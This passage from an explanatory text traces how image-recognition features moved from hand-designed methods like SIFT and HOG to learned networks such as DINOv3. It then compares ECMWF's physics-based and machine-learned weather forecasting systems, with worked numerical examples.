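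The program measures the *gradients* around each point, meaning how steeply the brightness changes and in which direction. It finds the main direction and measures the others relative to it, so rotating the photograph has little effect on the result. Then it lays a 4-by-4 grid over the patch and adds up the strength of the gradients in eight directions in each square, which gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

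Lowe could work out from the arithmetic which changes to a picture would have little or no effect on these numbers. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 10 and 30, a difference of 20. Brightening the whole picture by 50 makes them 60 and 80, and the difference is still 20. Doubling the contrast doubles every difference, but the program then rescales the 128 numbers to a fixed overall length, which cancels the doubling. Small movements also have little effect, because a gradient can shift by up to four sample positions and still count towards the same square.

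Lowe chose many of the settings by experiment. For instance, he capped each of the 128 numbers at 0.2 because changes in lighting can make a few gradients very strong. He also found that finer grids could make matching worse because they were more sensitive to distortion. So data influenced this hand-written program too, but a person ran the tests and typed in the numbers.

HOG, short for histograms of oriented gradients, uses much the same measurements to describe a whole window instead of separate points. Dalal and Triggs introduced it in 2005 to find pedestrians. Their program divided a window of 64 by 128 pixels into cells of 8 by 8, added up the gradients in nine directions in each cell, and adjusted the totals for local contrast. This produced 3,780 numbers. As in the early junk filters, people chose what to measure, and a learning algorithm found a weight for each number.

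Designers knew exactly what each feature computed, but this did not tell them where the complete system would fail. In *HOGgles*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2013) converted HOG features back into pictures. Some patches that a detector had mistaken for cars looked like cars in the reconstruction but nothing like cars in the original photograph. The features had discarded the details that would have distinguished these patches from cars.

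### Sparse coding and training one layer at a time

A learning algorithm can find edge features in photographs without a designer specifying them. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field set out to explain cells in the visual cortex of mammals that respond to an edge of a particular position, angle and width. They described each small patch of a natural photograph as a weighted sum of features. Their algorithm adjusted the features so that the sum closely matched the patch while most of the weights stayed near zero, an approach called *sparse coding*.

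The features it found looked like short edges at various places and angles. In a longer follow-up, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), the two researchers wrote that keeping the output sparse could account for the properties of the cells. Sparsity probably works because edges are common in photographs and one edge accounts for many pixels at once. Although people chose the requirement that few features be active, the edges were learned from the photographs.

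Detecting a face takes much more than detecting edges. Researchers tried adding layers so that later features could combine earlier ones, but this rarely worked. *Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) reports that networks with many layers had generally performed no better than those with one or two hidden layers, and often worse. Researchers seldom published such failures. One likely reason for the failures was that training started from random weights and got stuck at poor solutions.

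In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh described a way to train networks with several layers in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*. They trained the first layer on the input, used its outputs as the data for the next layer, and so on. This divided the training into small problems, one for each layer. They then adjusted all the layers together, a step called *fine-tuning*. The term now usually means further training of a finished network on a smaller, chosen set of data. With three hidden layers, their network became a very good model of handwritten digits and their labels.

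Designers could also write the lowest features by hand and use a learning algorithm to find the rest. In *Unsupervised Feature Learning by Deep Sparse Coding* (2013), He, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues computed SIFT's 128 numbers for each patch and fed them into layers of sparse coding. They used labels only for the classifier at the end. On Caltech-101, a collection of pictures in 101 categories, accuracy rose from 75.7% with one learned layer to 78.2% with three.

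### Ten million video frames

Most of this early work used small networks and tiny pictures, often 32 by 32 pixels, and had mainly produced detectors for edges and blobs. Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Stanford University and Google suspected that scale was part of the problem. For *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), they took one frame, at 200 by 200 pixels, from each of 10 million YouTube videos. They wanted to know whether a network could develop a unit that responds to faces without any labelled faces. A *unit* (they call it a neuron) is the part of a network that computes one feature.

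Their network repeated the same stage three times, and each stage had three steps.

1. *Filtering.* Each unit computes a weighted sum over a small region. In the first stage this region, its *receptive field*, is 18 by 18 pixels. Units at different positions have their own weights.
2. *Pooling.* Each pooling unit takes a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter outputs, squares them, adds them up and takes the square root. If an edge moves slightly, so that the activity in a pool of two units changes from (5, 0) to (0, 5), the pooled output is 5 both times.
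3. *Normalisation.* The network subtracts from each output a weighted average of its neighbours, then divides by a measure of how strong the outputs nearby are. A high-contrast area therefore does not drown out the rest of the picture.

This gives nine layers and about 1 billion parameters, when other large networks had around 10 million. Training took three days on 1,000 machines.

The learning algorithm adjusted the filters to lower a cost, added up over all the pictures:

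cost = ‖W₂W₁ᵀx − x‖² + λ Σⱼ √(ε + Hⱼ(W₁ᵀx)²)

Here x is the input to a stage, written as a list of numbers. The weights W₁ turn it into the outputs of the filter units, and W₂ turns those outputs back into an approximation of x. The first term is the squared error of this reconstruction. The second is the sparsity penalty. For each pool j, it adds up the squared outputs of the pool's filter units, weighted by Hⱼ, and takes the square root. The constant ε is tiny, and λ, which sets the importance of the penalty, was 0.1.

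Suppose a picture has two pixels, with values 3 and 4, and the network has a single unit, with a pool to itself and the same weights in both directions. If the weights are (0.6, 0.8) and ε is left out, the unit's output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. Multiplying the weights by 5 gives back the original values, (3, 4).

| Weights of the unit | Output | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
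| (0.6, 0.8) | 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 3 | (3, 0) | 16 | 0.3 | 16.3 |

For the picture (4, 0), the ranking reverses. The unit with weights (1, 0) has a loss of 0.4, and the one with weights (0.6, 0.8) has a loss of about 10.5. Which weights are good depends on which patterns are common in the training pictures.

The penalty matters when there are more units. A network with two units, (1, 0) and (0, 1), reconstructs (3, 4) perfectly, with outputs of 3 and 4. So does one with (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), with outputs of 5 and 0. If each unit has its own pool, the penalties are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the second pair, in which only one unit is active. But if the units (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a pool, their penalty falls to 0.1 × √(9 + 16) = 0.5. Units that are often active together have a smaller penalty when they share a pool, so training tends to group related features.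 The cost function does not refer to faces or any other object.

### The face unit and its controls

To look for a face detector, Le and colleagues collected 37,000 test pictures, 13,026 of them showing faces. For every unit they tried 20 thresholds, counting any output above the threshold as "face", and recorded the best accuracy. They searched several alternatives in the same way.

| What gave the answer | Accuracy on faces |
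|---|---|
| Always answering "no face" | 64.8% |
| Best unit in the same network before training | 67.0% |
| Best unit in a plain autoencoder with six layers | 70.9% |
| Best unit in the trained network's first layer | 71.0% |
| Best unit in a plain autoencoder with three layers | 72.3% |
| Best unit after training on pictures without faces | 72.5% |
| K-means, which sorts pictures into groups of similar ones | 72.5% |
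| Best linear filter, out of 100,000 | 74.0% |
| Best unit after training without the normalisation step | 78.5% |
| Best unit in the full network | 81.7% |

A *linear filter* here is a patch from the training pictures used as a template, and an *autoencoder* is a network trained to reproduce its own input.

The 81.7% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because most of the test pictures have no face. A program that always answers "no face" makes 13,026 mistakes, and the best unit still makes about 6,800. The researchers also inflated the figure by using the labels of the test pictures to choose the unit and its threshold. But they searched the untrained network in the same way and got only 67.0%, so a lucky choice among many units explains little of the result.

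The control experiment without faces is the most informative. The researchers ran an ordinary face detector over the training pictures, removed every picture in which it found a face, and trained again. Accuracy fell by nine points, to slightly below the best template. The face unit therefore depended on faces in the data, even though the detector had found them in fewer than 3% of 100,000 random patches. Removing those pictures must also have removed a lot of hair and shoulders, so the missing faces may not account for the whole drop. This is also a blunt way to control what a network learns. The researchers removed a feature without knowing where it was, but they had to train the network again, and they measured only the effect on face detection.

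Depth alone did not produce the face unit. The six-layer autoencoder did slightly worse than the three-layer one, although both trained on the same 1,000 machines for three days. Normalisation accounts for only 3.2 points of the difference between the full network and the alternatives. The rest presumably comes from pooling and the sparsity penalty, but none of the experiments separates their effects.

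Training did not use labels, but the researchers needed them afterwards to find the face unit, which they did by testing every unit on labelled pictures. They had to search because nobody could have said beforehand whether a face unit would appear or which unit it would be, and the network didn't attach the word "face" to anything. As a check, they had a computer search for the input that made the unit respond most strongly, and the result looked like a face. They also tested the unit on enlarged and shifted versions of ten pictures of faces, and on ten sequences of turning heads. It kept responding over a fair range of these changes. Le and colleagues had to measure these tolerances, whereas Lowe had been able to derive some of SIFT's from its formulas.

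Other units responded to cat faces, with about 75% accuracy, and to human bodies, with about 77%. The best templates reached roughly 68% for both. The press mostly remembered the experiment for the cat result, although it was the weakest.

Before training began, people set the size of the receptive fields, the number of stages, the form of the normalisation and the penalty of 0.1. The pooling weights Hⱼ were all equal and never changed. These choices reflect an assumption that nearby pixels in a picture belong together and that small shifts rarely matter. SIFT's grid reflects the same assumption. The researchers reported that changing the size of the receptive fields or the number of features affected face detection only slightly.

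### What the unlabelled pictures added

Le and colleagues then moved from finding single useful units to recognising objects, using ImageNet, a large collection of pictures that people had sorted into categories. On top of the network they put one logistic classifier per category, with the same formula as the learned junk filter. They used the labels to train first the classifiers and then the whole network. As a control, they trained an identical network from random weights, without the unlabelled stage.

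| | About 10,000 categories | About 22,000 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier result | 16.7% | 9.3% |
| Network trained only with labels | 16.1% | 13.6% |
| Network first trained without labels | 19.2% | 15.8% |

With 22,000 categories, where guessing would be right less than 0.005% of the time, the paper reports a relative improvement of 70% over the earlier best. Most of that came from training the large network with labels alone, which gained 4.3 percentage points, while unlabelled training added 2.2. With 10,000 categories, the network beat the earlier method only when it had unlabelled training, and lost narrowly without it (16.1% against 16.7%). The researchers split the collection into training and test pictures differently from the earlier work, so differences that small are uncertain. The unlabelled pictures for this experiment also included ImageNet's own as well as the video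 frames, so the network had already trained on pictures like those it had to classify.

Later in 2012, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton described a much more influential network, trained entirely on labelled pictures, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. It soon became known as AlexNet. They trained it on about 1.2 million pictures in 1,000 categories, using two graphics cards for five or six days. It had only 60 million parameters, partly because it was *convolutional*, meaning that it applied the same small filters at every position in the picture, whereas Le and colleagues' network learned separate filters for different positions. In that year's ImageNet competition, an average of several such networks left the right category out of its five best guesses for 15.3% of the pictures. The runner-up, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed features, did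 so for 26.2%.

Krizhevsky and his colleagues left out pretraining on unlabelled pictures to keep things simple, although they expected it to help. So the difficulty of training deep networks, which Hinton's 2006 method had addressed, was no longer a reason to avoid them, given enough labels, faster hardware and a few design changes. AlexNet's first layer consisted mostly of edge detectors and patches of colour. Lowe had written edges into his program, Olshausen and Field had obtained them from a sparsity requirement, and AlexNet learned them by being trained to predict category names.

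### Learning without labels returns

Labelled data dominated for most of the following decade. JFT, a private collection at Google, grew to 300 million labelled pictures and later to billions. Labelling on that scale is expensive, and in fields such as medicine it takes specialists. Some researchers instead used the captions already attached to pictures on the web. Others used self-supervised tasks, such as restoring a picture's colours or filling in a missing region.

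A network trained to reconstruct pixels, as Le's was, can lower its error by reproducing every blade of grass, although that does little to distinguish a cow from a horse. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) instead train one network to match the features that another computes. DINOv3 is a family of image networks from Meta, and the largest has 6.7 billion parameters.

Training uses two networks of the same design, the *student* and the *teacher*. Software cuts two large pieces and eight small ones out of each picture. The teacher processes only the large pieces, while the student processes pieces of both sizes. Each network converts a piece into probabilities over a large set of categories that have no names or predefined meaning. The learning algorithm adjusts the student to lower

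−Σ t log s

for different pieces of the same picture, where t is the teacher's probability for a category and s is the student's. AlphaZero's network learned to match the results of its search with a term of the same form. A piece showing a dog's ear and another showing the whole dog should thus lead to similar outputs, which favours features that the parts of one scene have in common. The algorithm does not train the teacher directly. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's.

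This objective has the same loophole that Samuel noticed in checkers. Both networks can reach the lowest possible loss, 0, by always giving probability 1 to the same category, whatever the picture, but the features are then useless. By comparison, if the teacher's probabilities for two categories are 0.9 and 0.1, a student that matches them exactly still has a loss of 0.33. To prevent this, DINOv3 adjusts the outputs so that each batch of pictures spreads over many categories, and adds a term that pushes the features of different pictures apart. It also hides parts of the picture from the student, which then has to match the teacher's output for the hidden parts.

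To assemble the training data, the engineers began with about 17 billion pictures from public Instagram posts, used an earlier network, DINOv2, to sort them into groups of similar pictures, and sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.689 billion. They added existing research collections, including ImageNet without its labels, and pictures similar to those in the collections. In shorter test runs with the same learning algorithm, this mixture raised accuracy at identifying plant and animal species from 70.1% with the raw pictures to 87.0%. The training was "unsupervised" in that it used no labels, but people, with the help of an older network, still decided what the system would learn from.

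They also had to repair it. As training went on, the features for whole pictures kept improving, but after about 200,000 steps the features for small patches got worse. Patches of unrelated objects became more and more alike, and the network became less useful for outlining objects. The engineers' remedy, *Gram anchoring*, compares the student with a copy of the teacher from early in training, when the patch features were still good. It adds the cost

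‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

where each row of X_S contains the student's features for one patch, scaled to length 1, and X_G contains those of the early copy. Multiplying each matrix by its transpose gives the similarity of every pair of patches. Suppose the early copy has the features (1, 0) for a patch of sky and (0, 1) for a patch of roof, a similarity of 0. If the student's features are (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), their similarity is 0.8, and the cost is 2 × 0.8² = 1.28, because each pair appears twice in the matrix. If they are (0, 1) and (−1, 0), both have changed completely, but their similarity is still 0 and so is the cost. The features can therefore go on changing as long as the relations between patches stay the same.

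The engineers switched this on after a million steps, and it repaired the patch features within about 10,000 more. In their tests, the score for outlining objects, which measures how well the predicted regions overlap with regions people drew, rose from 50.3 to 55.7. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 88.2% to 88.0%. Improving one ability this much while hardly changing another is unusually precise control for a learned system. The engineers could do it only because they had a test that exposed the fault and an early copy of the network that didn't have it.

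Siméoni and colleagues tested the finished network by keeping its weights fixed and training only a linear classifier on its features, using ImageNet's labels. It reached 88.4% accuracy on 1,000 categories, compared with 89.3% for the best network trained on captions and 89.5% for a very large one trained on labelled pictures, whose makers tested it slightly differently. (The 15.8% from 2012 is not comparable, because that test had 22,000 categories.) DINOv3 clearly outperformed networks trained on captions on tasks that depend on small patches.

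People still have to connect such features to a particular job. Xu, Udupa and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting DINOv3-Based Self-Supervised Features for Robust Few-Shot Medical Image Segmentation*, used the unchanged DINOv3 features to outline parts of the heart in medical scans. Accuracy dropped sharply when they reduced the number of labelled training examples from 20 to 2. They suspect the cause was the part of the system that turns features into outlines, which started from random weights and needed varied examples, rather than the features themselves. The usual remedy of adding noisy or brightened copies of the scans may help little here, because DINOv3's features hardly change when the picture does. That stability is normally an advantage, but here it left the rest of the system with less to learn from.

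### What the features respond to

A high score does not show which properties of a picture a network uses. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture. The changes they found were barely visible. Separately trained networks also misclassified many of the altered pictures, which are called *adversarial examples*.

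Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a simple explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). If a unit adds up 40,000 pixels, each multiplied by a weight of 0.01 or −0.01, and its total for some picture is −2, the junk filter's formula turns that into a probability of 0.12. Suppose every pixel with a positive weight is then raised by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, and every pixel with a negative weight is lowered by the same amount. Each change adds only 0.0001 to the total, but together they add 4, and the probability rises to 0.88. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the total by about 0.02. In their best-known example, a network classified a picture as a panda with 57.7% confidence and the altered version as a gibbon with 99.3%.

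On this account, the weakness comes from adding up many small inputs, so a simple linear classifier has it too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that networks are also vulnerable because they rely on useful patterns that people don't use. They altered pictures slightly until a network misclassified them, then labelled each picture with that wrong category. To a person, the pictures looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat", for example. Yet a new network trained only on these pictures classified ordinary, correctly labelled photographs far better than chance. The invisible changes must therefore have contained patterns that go with the categories in normal photographs, and the objective didn't penalize the learning algorithm for using them.

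The most common defence is to add attacked pictures to the training data, much as KataGo's developers added ring positions. This helps only partly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reported a record of about 74% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in only ten categories. Ordinary networks get well over 90% of the same pictures right when nobody tampers with them.

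Some of the patterns that networks use are visible to people. Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. When people named one of the two, they chose the shape about 96% of the time. A standard network trained on ImageNet chose it about 22% of the time. The researchers then repainted the training pictures in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category, and a network trained on these chose the shape about 81% of the time. The preference for texture therefore depended on the training pictures. In ordinary photographs, texture is often enough to identify the category, so training on them did not push the network to use shape instead.

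Backgrounds can work the same way. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) pasted objects onto other backgrounds. When they chose the most misleading background for each object, networks got up to 87.5% of the pictures wrong. Researchers call a pattern like this a *shortcut* because it works on the training data and on test pictures from the same source but fails elsewhere. An ordinary test cannot reveal a shortcut, just as KataGo's games against normal opponents did not reveal that it misjudged rings.

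Newer networks depend less on these shortcuts. Dehghani, Djolonga and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their network chose shape over texture in up to 87% of cases. A classifier that used DINOv3's features and was trained only on ImageNet's ordinary training pictures reached 71.3% accuracy on sketches, which have hardly any texture or colour, up from 65.4% for DINOv2. On ObjectNet, a set of household objects photographed at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds, it reached 79.0%, up from 66.4%. Part of the improvement may be due to the greater variety of pictures in DINOv3's training data.

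DINOv3 also scored 86.9% on ImageNet-A, a test whose "A" stands for "adversarial". The test consists of unaltered natural photographs that people selected because an older network had misclassified them. A network can do well on them and still fail when someone computes a small change to the pixels to mislead it.

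## Weather forecasts: physics equations and a trained network

Weather forecasters have so far kept both hand-written programs and trained networks, whereas Stockfish's developers deleted their hand-written evaluation once a network had made it unnecessary. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) runs the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS), a program built on the physics of the atmosphere. Since February 2025 it has also run the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), a network trained on past weather. Both start from the same estimate of the current weather, so they are fairly easy to compare.

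### One step of a forecast

The IFS divides the atmosphere into a grid with points about 9 km apart on each of 137 levels. At each point it stores numbers such as temperature, humidity and wind. Equations in the code give how fast each number is changing. The program multiplies that rate by a short time step, adds the result to the old number, and repeats the calculation from the new state.

One part of the temperature equation covers the wind bringing in warmer or colder air. In simplified form it is

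change in temperature = −(wind speed) × (temperature rise per metre downwind) × (time step)

Suppose the wind blows from the west at 10 metres per second, and the temperature rises by 1°C for every 100 km towards the east. The wind brings cooler air, so after ten minutes a given point is 10 × 0.00001 × 600 = 0.06°C colder. Other terms in the equation add the effects of sunlight, condensing water and other processes. A ten-day forecast would take 1,440 ten-minute steps.

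Some processes are too small for the grid. A shower may be only a kilometre or two across, so the program can't follow it from point to point. Developers instead write formulas, called *parametrisations*, that estimate the combined effect of all the showers in a grid cell from the cell's average temperature and humidity. These formulas contain constants that people adjust partly by checking which values give good forecasts. Developers also revise the formulas themselves. In May 2026, ECMWF introduced a fundamentally revised scheme for convection, the rising of warm air that produces showers, and rain that forms over the sea now moves further inland in its forecasts (ECMWF, 2026).

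*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes the learned system. The network takes the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, on a grid of about 30 km with 13 levels, and outputs the state six hours from now. It contains no equation for wind carrying heat. To forecast further ahead, the program feeds the network its own output. The current state and the six-hour forecast become the inputs for the twelve-hour forecast, and forty steps produce a ten-day forecast.

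The engineers first trained the network to predict single steps, using a record of the weather from 1979 to 2022. Training minimized the squared difference between the predicted and recorded states, with weights that people chose for each variable and height. In a real forecast, however, the inputs from the second step onwards contain the network's own errors, which are absent from the historical record. The engineers therefore fine-tuned the network on longer and longer runs, up to twelve steps, so that it learned to continue from its own predictions.

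Training to minimise squared error also encourages vague forecasts. Suppose a storm is equally likely to pass over either of two towns, bringing wind of 30 metres per second to that town and 10 to the other. A forecast that picks one town has a squared error at each town of 0 if it is right and 400 if it is wrong, so its expected error is 200. A forecast of 20 for both towns always has a squared error of 100. Training therefore favours a forecast of 20 metres per second, which neither town will get, and the effect grows as forecasts reach further ahead and become less certain.

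ECMWF's second learned system, AIFS ENS, reduces this problem by producing an *ensemble*, a set of about 50 different forecasts. The IFS has long done this by starting from slightly different states. As Lang and Magnusson, in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain, the network instead receives random noise as well, and trains on a score for sets of forecasts, the *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS). For two forecasts a and b and an outcome y, a simple version is

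(|a − y| + |b − y|) / 2 − |a − b| / 2

and lower is better. If the outcome is 30, two forecasts of 20 score 10, while forecasts of 30 and 10 score 0. The second term removes the penalty for disagreement when the weather really is uncertain.

### How the two compare

When the AIFS went into service on 25 February 2025, ECMWF (2025) reported that it outperformed physics-based models on many measures, with gains of up to 20%, and used about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. The energy figure excludes training the network and producing its training data. A ten-day forecast takes about two and a half minutes on one graphics processor.

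The AIFS still had the advantage a year later. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, published in 2026, reported that AIFS errors were 5 to 15% lower than IFS errors for most variables in the medium range (up to 15 days ahead). Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, report an improvement of about 10% for rain and snow, equivalent to half a day to a day of extra warning. The IFS had also improved, with an upgrade in late 2024 bringing its largest gain in over a decade.

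Wind near the ground is an exception. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (Kocsis and Baran, June 2026) compared the two ensembles' forecasts of wind speed 10 metres above the ground with measurements from 9,246 weather stations. It used forecasts from July to November 2025 and scored those from the last 79 days. The uncorrected IFS forecasts were better at every range from 1 to 15 days, and the AIFS's CRPS was about 4% worse. One likely reason is the AIFS's coarser grid, because wind near the ground depends on hills, coasts and buildings that a 30 km cell averages away. Lang and Magnusson had also found the IFS better for near-ground wind when they checked forecasts against station measurements.

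Both systems did worse than a very simple forecast, which just used the last 50 wind speeds measured at the station. A forecast for a grid cell can be good and still be wrong for a sheltered valley inside it. Weather services therefore usually correct forecasts statistically. One of the methods that Kocsis and Baran tried replaces the ensemble with a bell-shaped curve, cut off at zero, with

centre = a + b² × (ensemble mean)

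spread² = c² + d² × (ensemble variance)

A learning algorithm sets a, b, c and d for each station from the previous 60 days. If a is 1 and b² is 0.5, a forecast of 8 metres per second becomes 5, which might suit a sheltered station.

After this correction, both systems beat the simple forecast up to day 11, and most of the difference between them disappeared. The IFS remained significantly better for the first four days and on day 15. From day 5 to day 12 the AIFS was slightly better, but the difference could have been due to chance. So the uncorrected IFS had been more accurate largely because its errors specific to each station were smaller, and four fitted numbers per station could remove much of that error from either system. The test covered only one variable and part of one year. In an assessment reproduced by Haiden and Chevallier, ECMWF's advisory committee found the AIFS better at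 forecasting 10-metre wind over Europe, with a larger advantage over flat land.

### What the network gets from the physics

The AIFS learned from ERA5's estimates of temperature, wind and humidity throughout the atmosphere, at six-hour intervals since 1979. Because nobody measured every point of the atmosphere that often, ECMWF produced the estimates by *reanalysis*, which means running a version of the IFS over past decades and repeatedly correcting it with the observations from the time. Where observations are sparse, the estimates depend heavily on the model's physics.

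For each new forecast, ECMWF combines a recent short-range forecast from the IFS with about 60 million observations from satellites, planes, buoys and ground stations. Both the IFS and the AIFS start from the resulting state, called the *analysis*. The AIFS can still become more accurate than the IFS because it is trained to predict states that observations have corrected, rather than the IFS's own forecasts. Stockfish's first network had a similar advantage because it learned from scores that a search had improved.

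Changing the physics model reveals how much the network depends on it. In May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS to Cycle 50r1. Clare, Hahner and colleagues report in *Implementation of AIFS v2* that when they started the old AIFS from the new analysis, its errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20%. The new analysis was meant to be an improvement, but the network had adapted to the statistical properties of the old one.

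Retraining removed most of the damage, although Chantry, Clare and colleagues (*Adapting the AIFS for 50r1*, 2026) had only five months of data from the new version. Fine-tuning on those months alone either overfitted, so that the network learned peculiarities of the small sample, or did not teach it enough. Mixing them with older data worked better. Errors over Arctic sea ice still rose by as much as 30% when the engineers measured each version against its own analysis, though the increase was less evident against observations. ECMWF (2026) tells its users that upgrading the IFS will probably mean upgrading the AIFS too.

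An earlier change, a new version of the IFS with different starting values for soil moisture, caused a stranger fault. Pinnington (2026), in *Adding Land Variables to the AIFS and introduction to Direct Observation Prediction*, describes blobs of rain in the forecast, far from any real weather system, which ECMWF's engineers called "rain pox". Rain makes soil wet, so the two go together in the training data, and the network had learned to predict rain from wet soil in a way that made no physical sense. Nobody noticed this while the soil values resembled those in training.

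The engineers corrected the soil values and retrained the network with a smaller weight on soil moisture in the objective, so that it would learn mainly the effect of rain on soil. The rain pox went away and the scores improved a little. As with KataGo's blind spot, the network had no rule to correct, so the engineers had to guess which change to the objective would weaken the link and then test the retrained network.

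ECMWF is also training a network to forecast directly from observations, without an analysis, which would remove much of this dependence. Pinnington's slides show the network's errors falling over successive versions in 2025. For the operational AIFS, though, *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) seems right that a decline in physics-based modelling would also damage the learned forecasts, because their data, starting states and benchmarks come from it.

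### Bounds on rainfall

Before 2025 the AIFS often predicted negative rainfall. It also predicted too much drizzle, and sometimes more rain from showers than rain in total. A network trained only to lower its average error can make these mistakes because nothing in its training requires its forecasts to behave like real rain. Moldovan and colleagues fixed these faults by adding a hand-written last step to the network.

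For total rainfall, the last step replaces every negative number with 0. For rain from showers, the network now outputs a fraction of the total. The last step limits this fraction to between 0 and 1, then multiplies it by the total. If the total is 5 mm and the raw fraction is 1.4, the fraction is cut to 1 and the forecast is 5 mm of rain from showers. The old network might have given 7 mm. These limits hold for any weights and any weather, much as a list of trusted senders applies whatever the junk filter behind it has learned.

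The engineers could have left the network alone and deleted negative values afterwards, as they had done before. Including the step in training changes what the network learns:

| Raw output (mm) | Actual rain (mm) | Squared error without the bound | Squared error with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| −0.3 | 2 | 5.29 | 4 |

Because the bound turns negative numbers into 0, the network can output any negative number on a dry day without causing an error, rather than having to output exactly 0. It can then use the sign to separate dry weather from wet. When the engineers removed the bound from the trained network to look at its raw output, they found a pattern nobody had specified, with strongly negative values over the Sahara that rose smoothly towards zero near areas of rain.

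The last row shows a drawback of the bound. The error is 4, and it would still be 4 if the output moved from −0.3 to −0.2, so the learning algorithm has no slope to follow at that point.

Rainfall forecasts gained about a day, so a four-day forecast became roughly as good as a three-day forecast had been. Because the new version also had more data and a better training schedule, the engineers tested the effect of the bound on total rainfall by retraining the network without it. That version did about as well as the old AIFS, so most of the improvement came from the bound, a few lines of code that people wrote, rather than from the extra data. The network still predicts rain above 10 mm too rarely, and the engineers did not require it to conserve mass or energy.

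### Weather without precedent

Average scores are a poor guide to how well a model forecasts the rarest weather, for which warnings matter most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts of such weather in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. For each place on land and each month, they took the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, the training period. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke these records, which gave 162,751 for heat, 32,991 for cold and 53,345 for wind. Neighbouring places count separately, so one heatwave can produce many cases.

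They compared the IFS's single high-resolution forecast with three learned systems, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, but not the AIFS. The learned systems were mostly better across all weather, but the IFS was better for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. The learned systems predicted too few records and underestimated how extreme they were. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken, as though the forecasts for each place had a soft upper limit. The results for 2018 were similar.

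Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. GraphCast was trained on squared error, so it forecasts an average of what might happen. The other two learned systems, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi, were trained on absolute error, which favours the median. Both the average and the median are rarely extreme. The IFS forecast is one possible course of the weather, so it can be extreme. The researchers therefore compared ensemble forecasts of heat in 2022, using two learned systems from Google, WeatherNext 2 and WeatherGen, that were trained to produce a range of outcomes.

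This time the learned systems did better, reversing the earlier result. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's *Brier score* was 24% better than the IFS ensemble's, and WeatherGen's was 21% better. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of a record and the outcome (1 if the record occurred, 0 if not). Between 39% and 45% of the records were hotter than every forecast in the IFS ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, reduced the IFS share to 9 to 16%, but its Brier score was still worse than those of the learned systems.

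The comparison depends on which data are treated as the truth. ERA5 shows 622,799 cases of record heat in 2022 and ECMWF's operational analysis shows 795,818, but only 317,268 cases appear in both. The learned systems clearly beat the IFS when scored against the analysis, on which their developers had fine-tuned them, but had mixed results when scored against ERA5. Measurements from 5,778 stations are a better test, and both learned systems beat the IFS again in that test, by 7 to 19%.

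I would not conclude that averaging explains everything Zhang and colleagues found. Their gap was widest for forecasts only a day or two ahead, when the weather is least uncertain and averaging should matter least. Wessel and colleagues also say their results do not rule out that learned models may have difficulty with weather beyond the training data. But for heat in one year, any such difficulty did not make the learned ensembles worse than the physics-based one.

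Controlling the training data is a cleaner way to test for that difficulty. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of the network FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One copy had all the data. Another had no tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest on the five-point scale, and others lacked only those in the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They then tested every copy on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

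All the copies forecast global weather about equally well, so an ordinary test would not have distinguished them. But according to the researchers' laboratory, the network could not forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. When Sun and colleagues removed only one ocean's strong storms from the training data, the network showed promise in forecasting them there, having learned from storms elsewhere. This is plausible because such networks use much the same weights all over the globe, so they can apply what they learn about one ocean to another.

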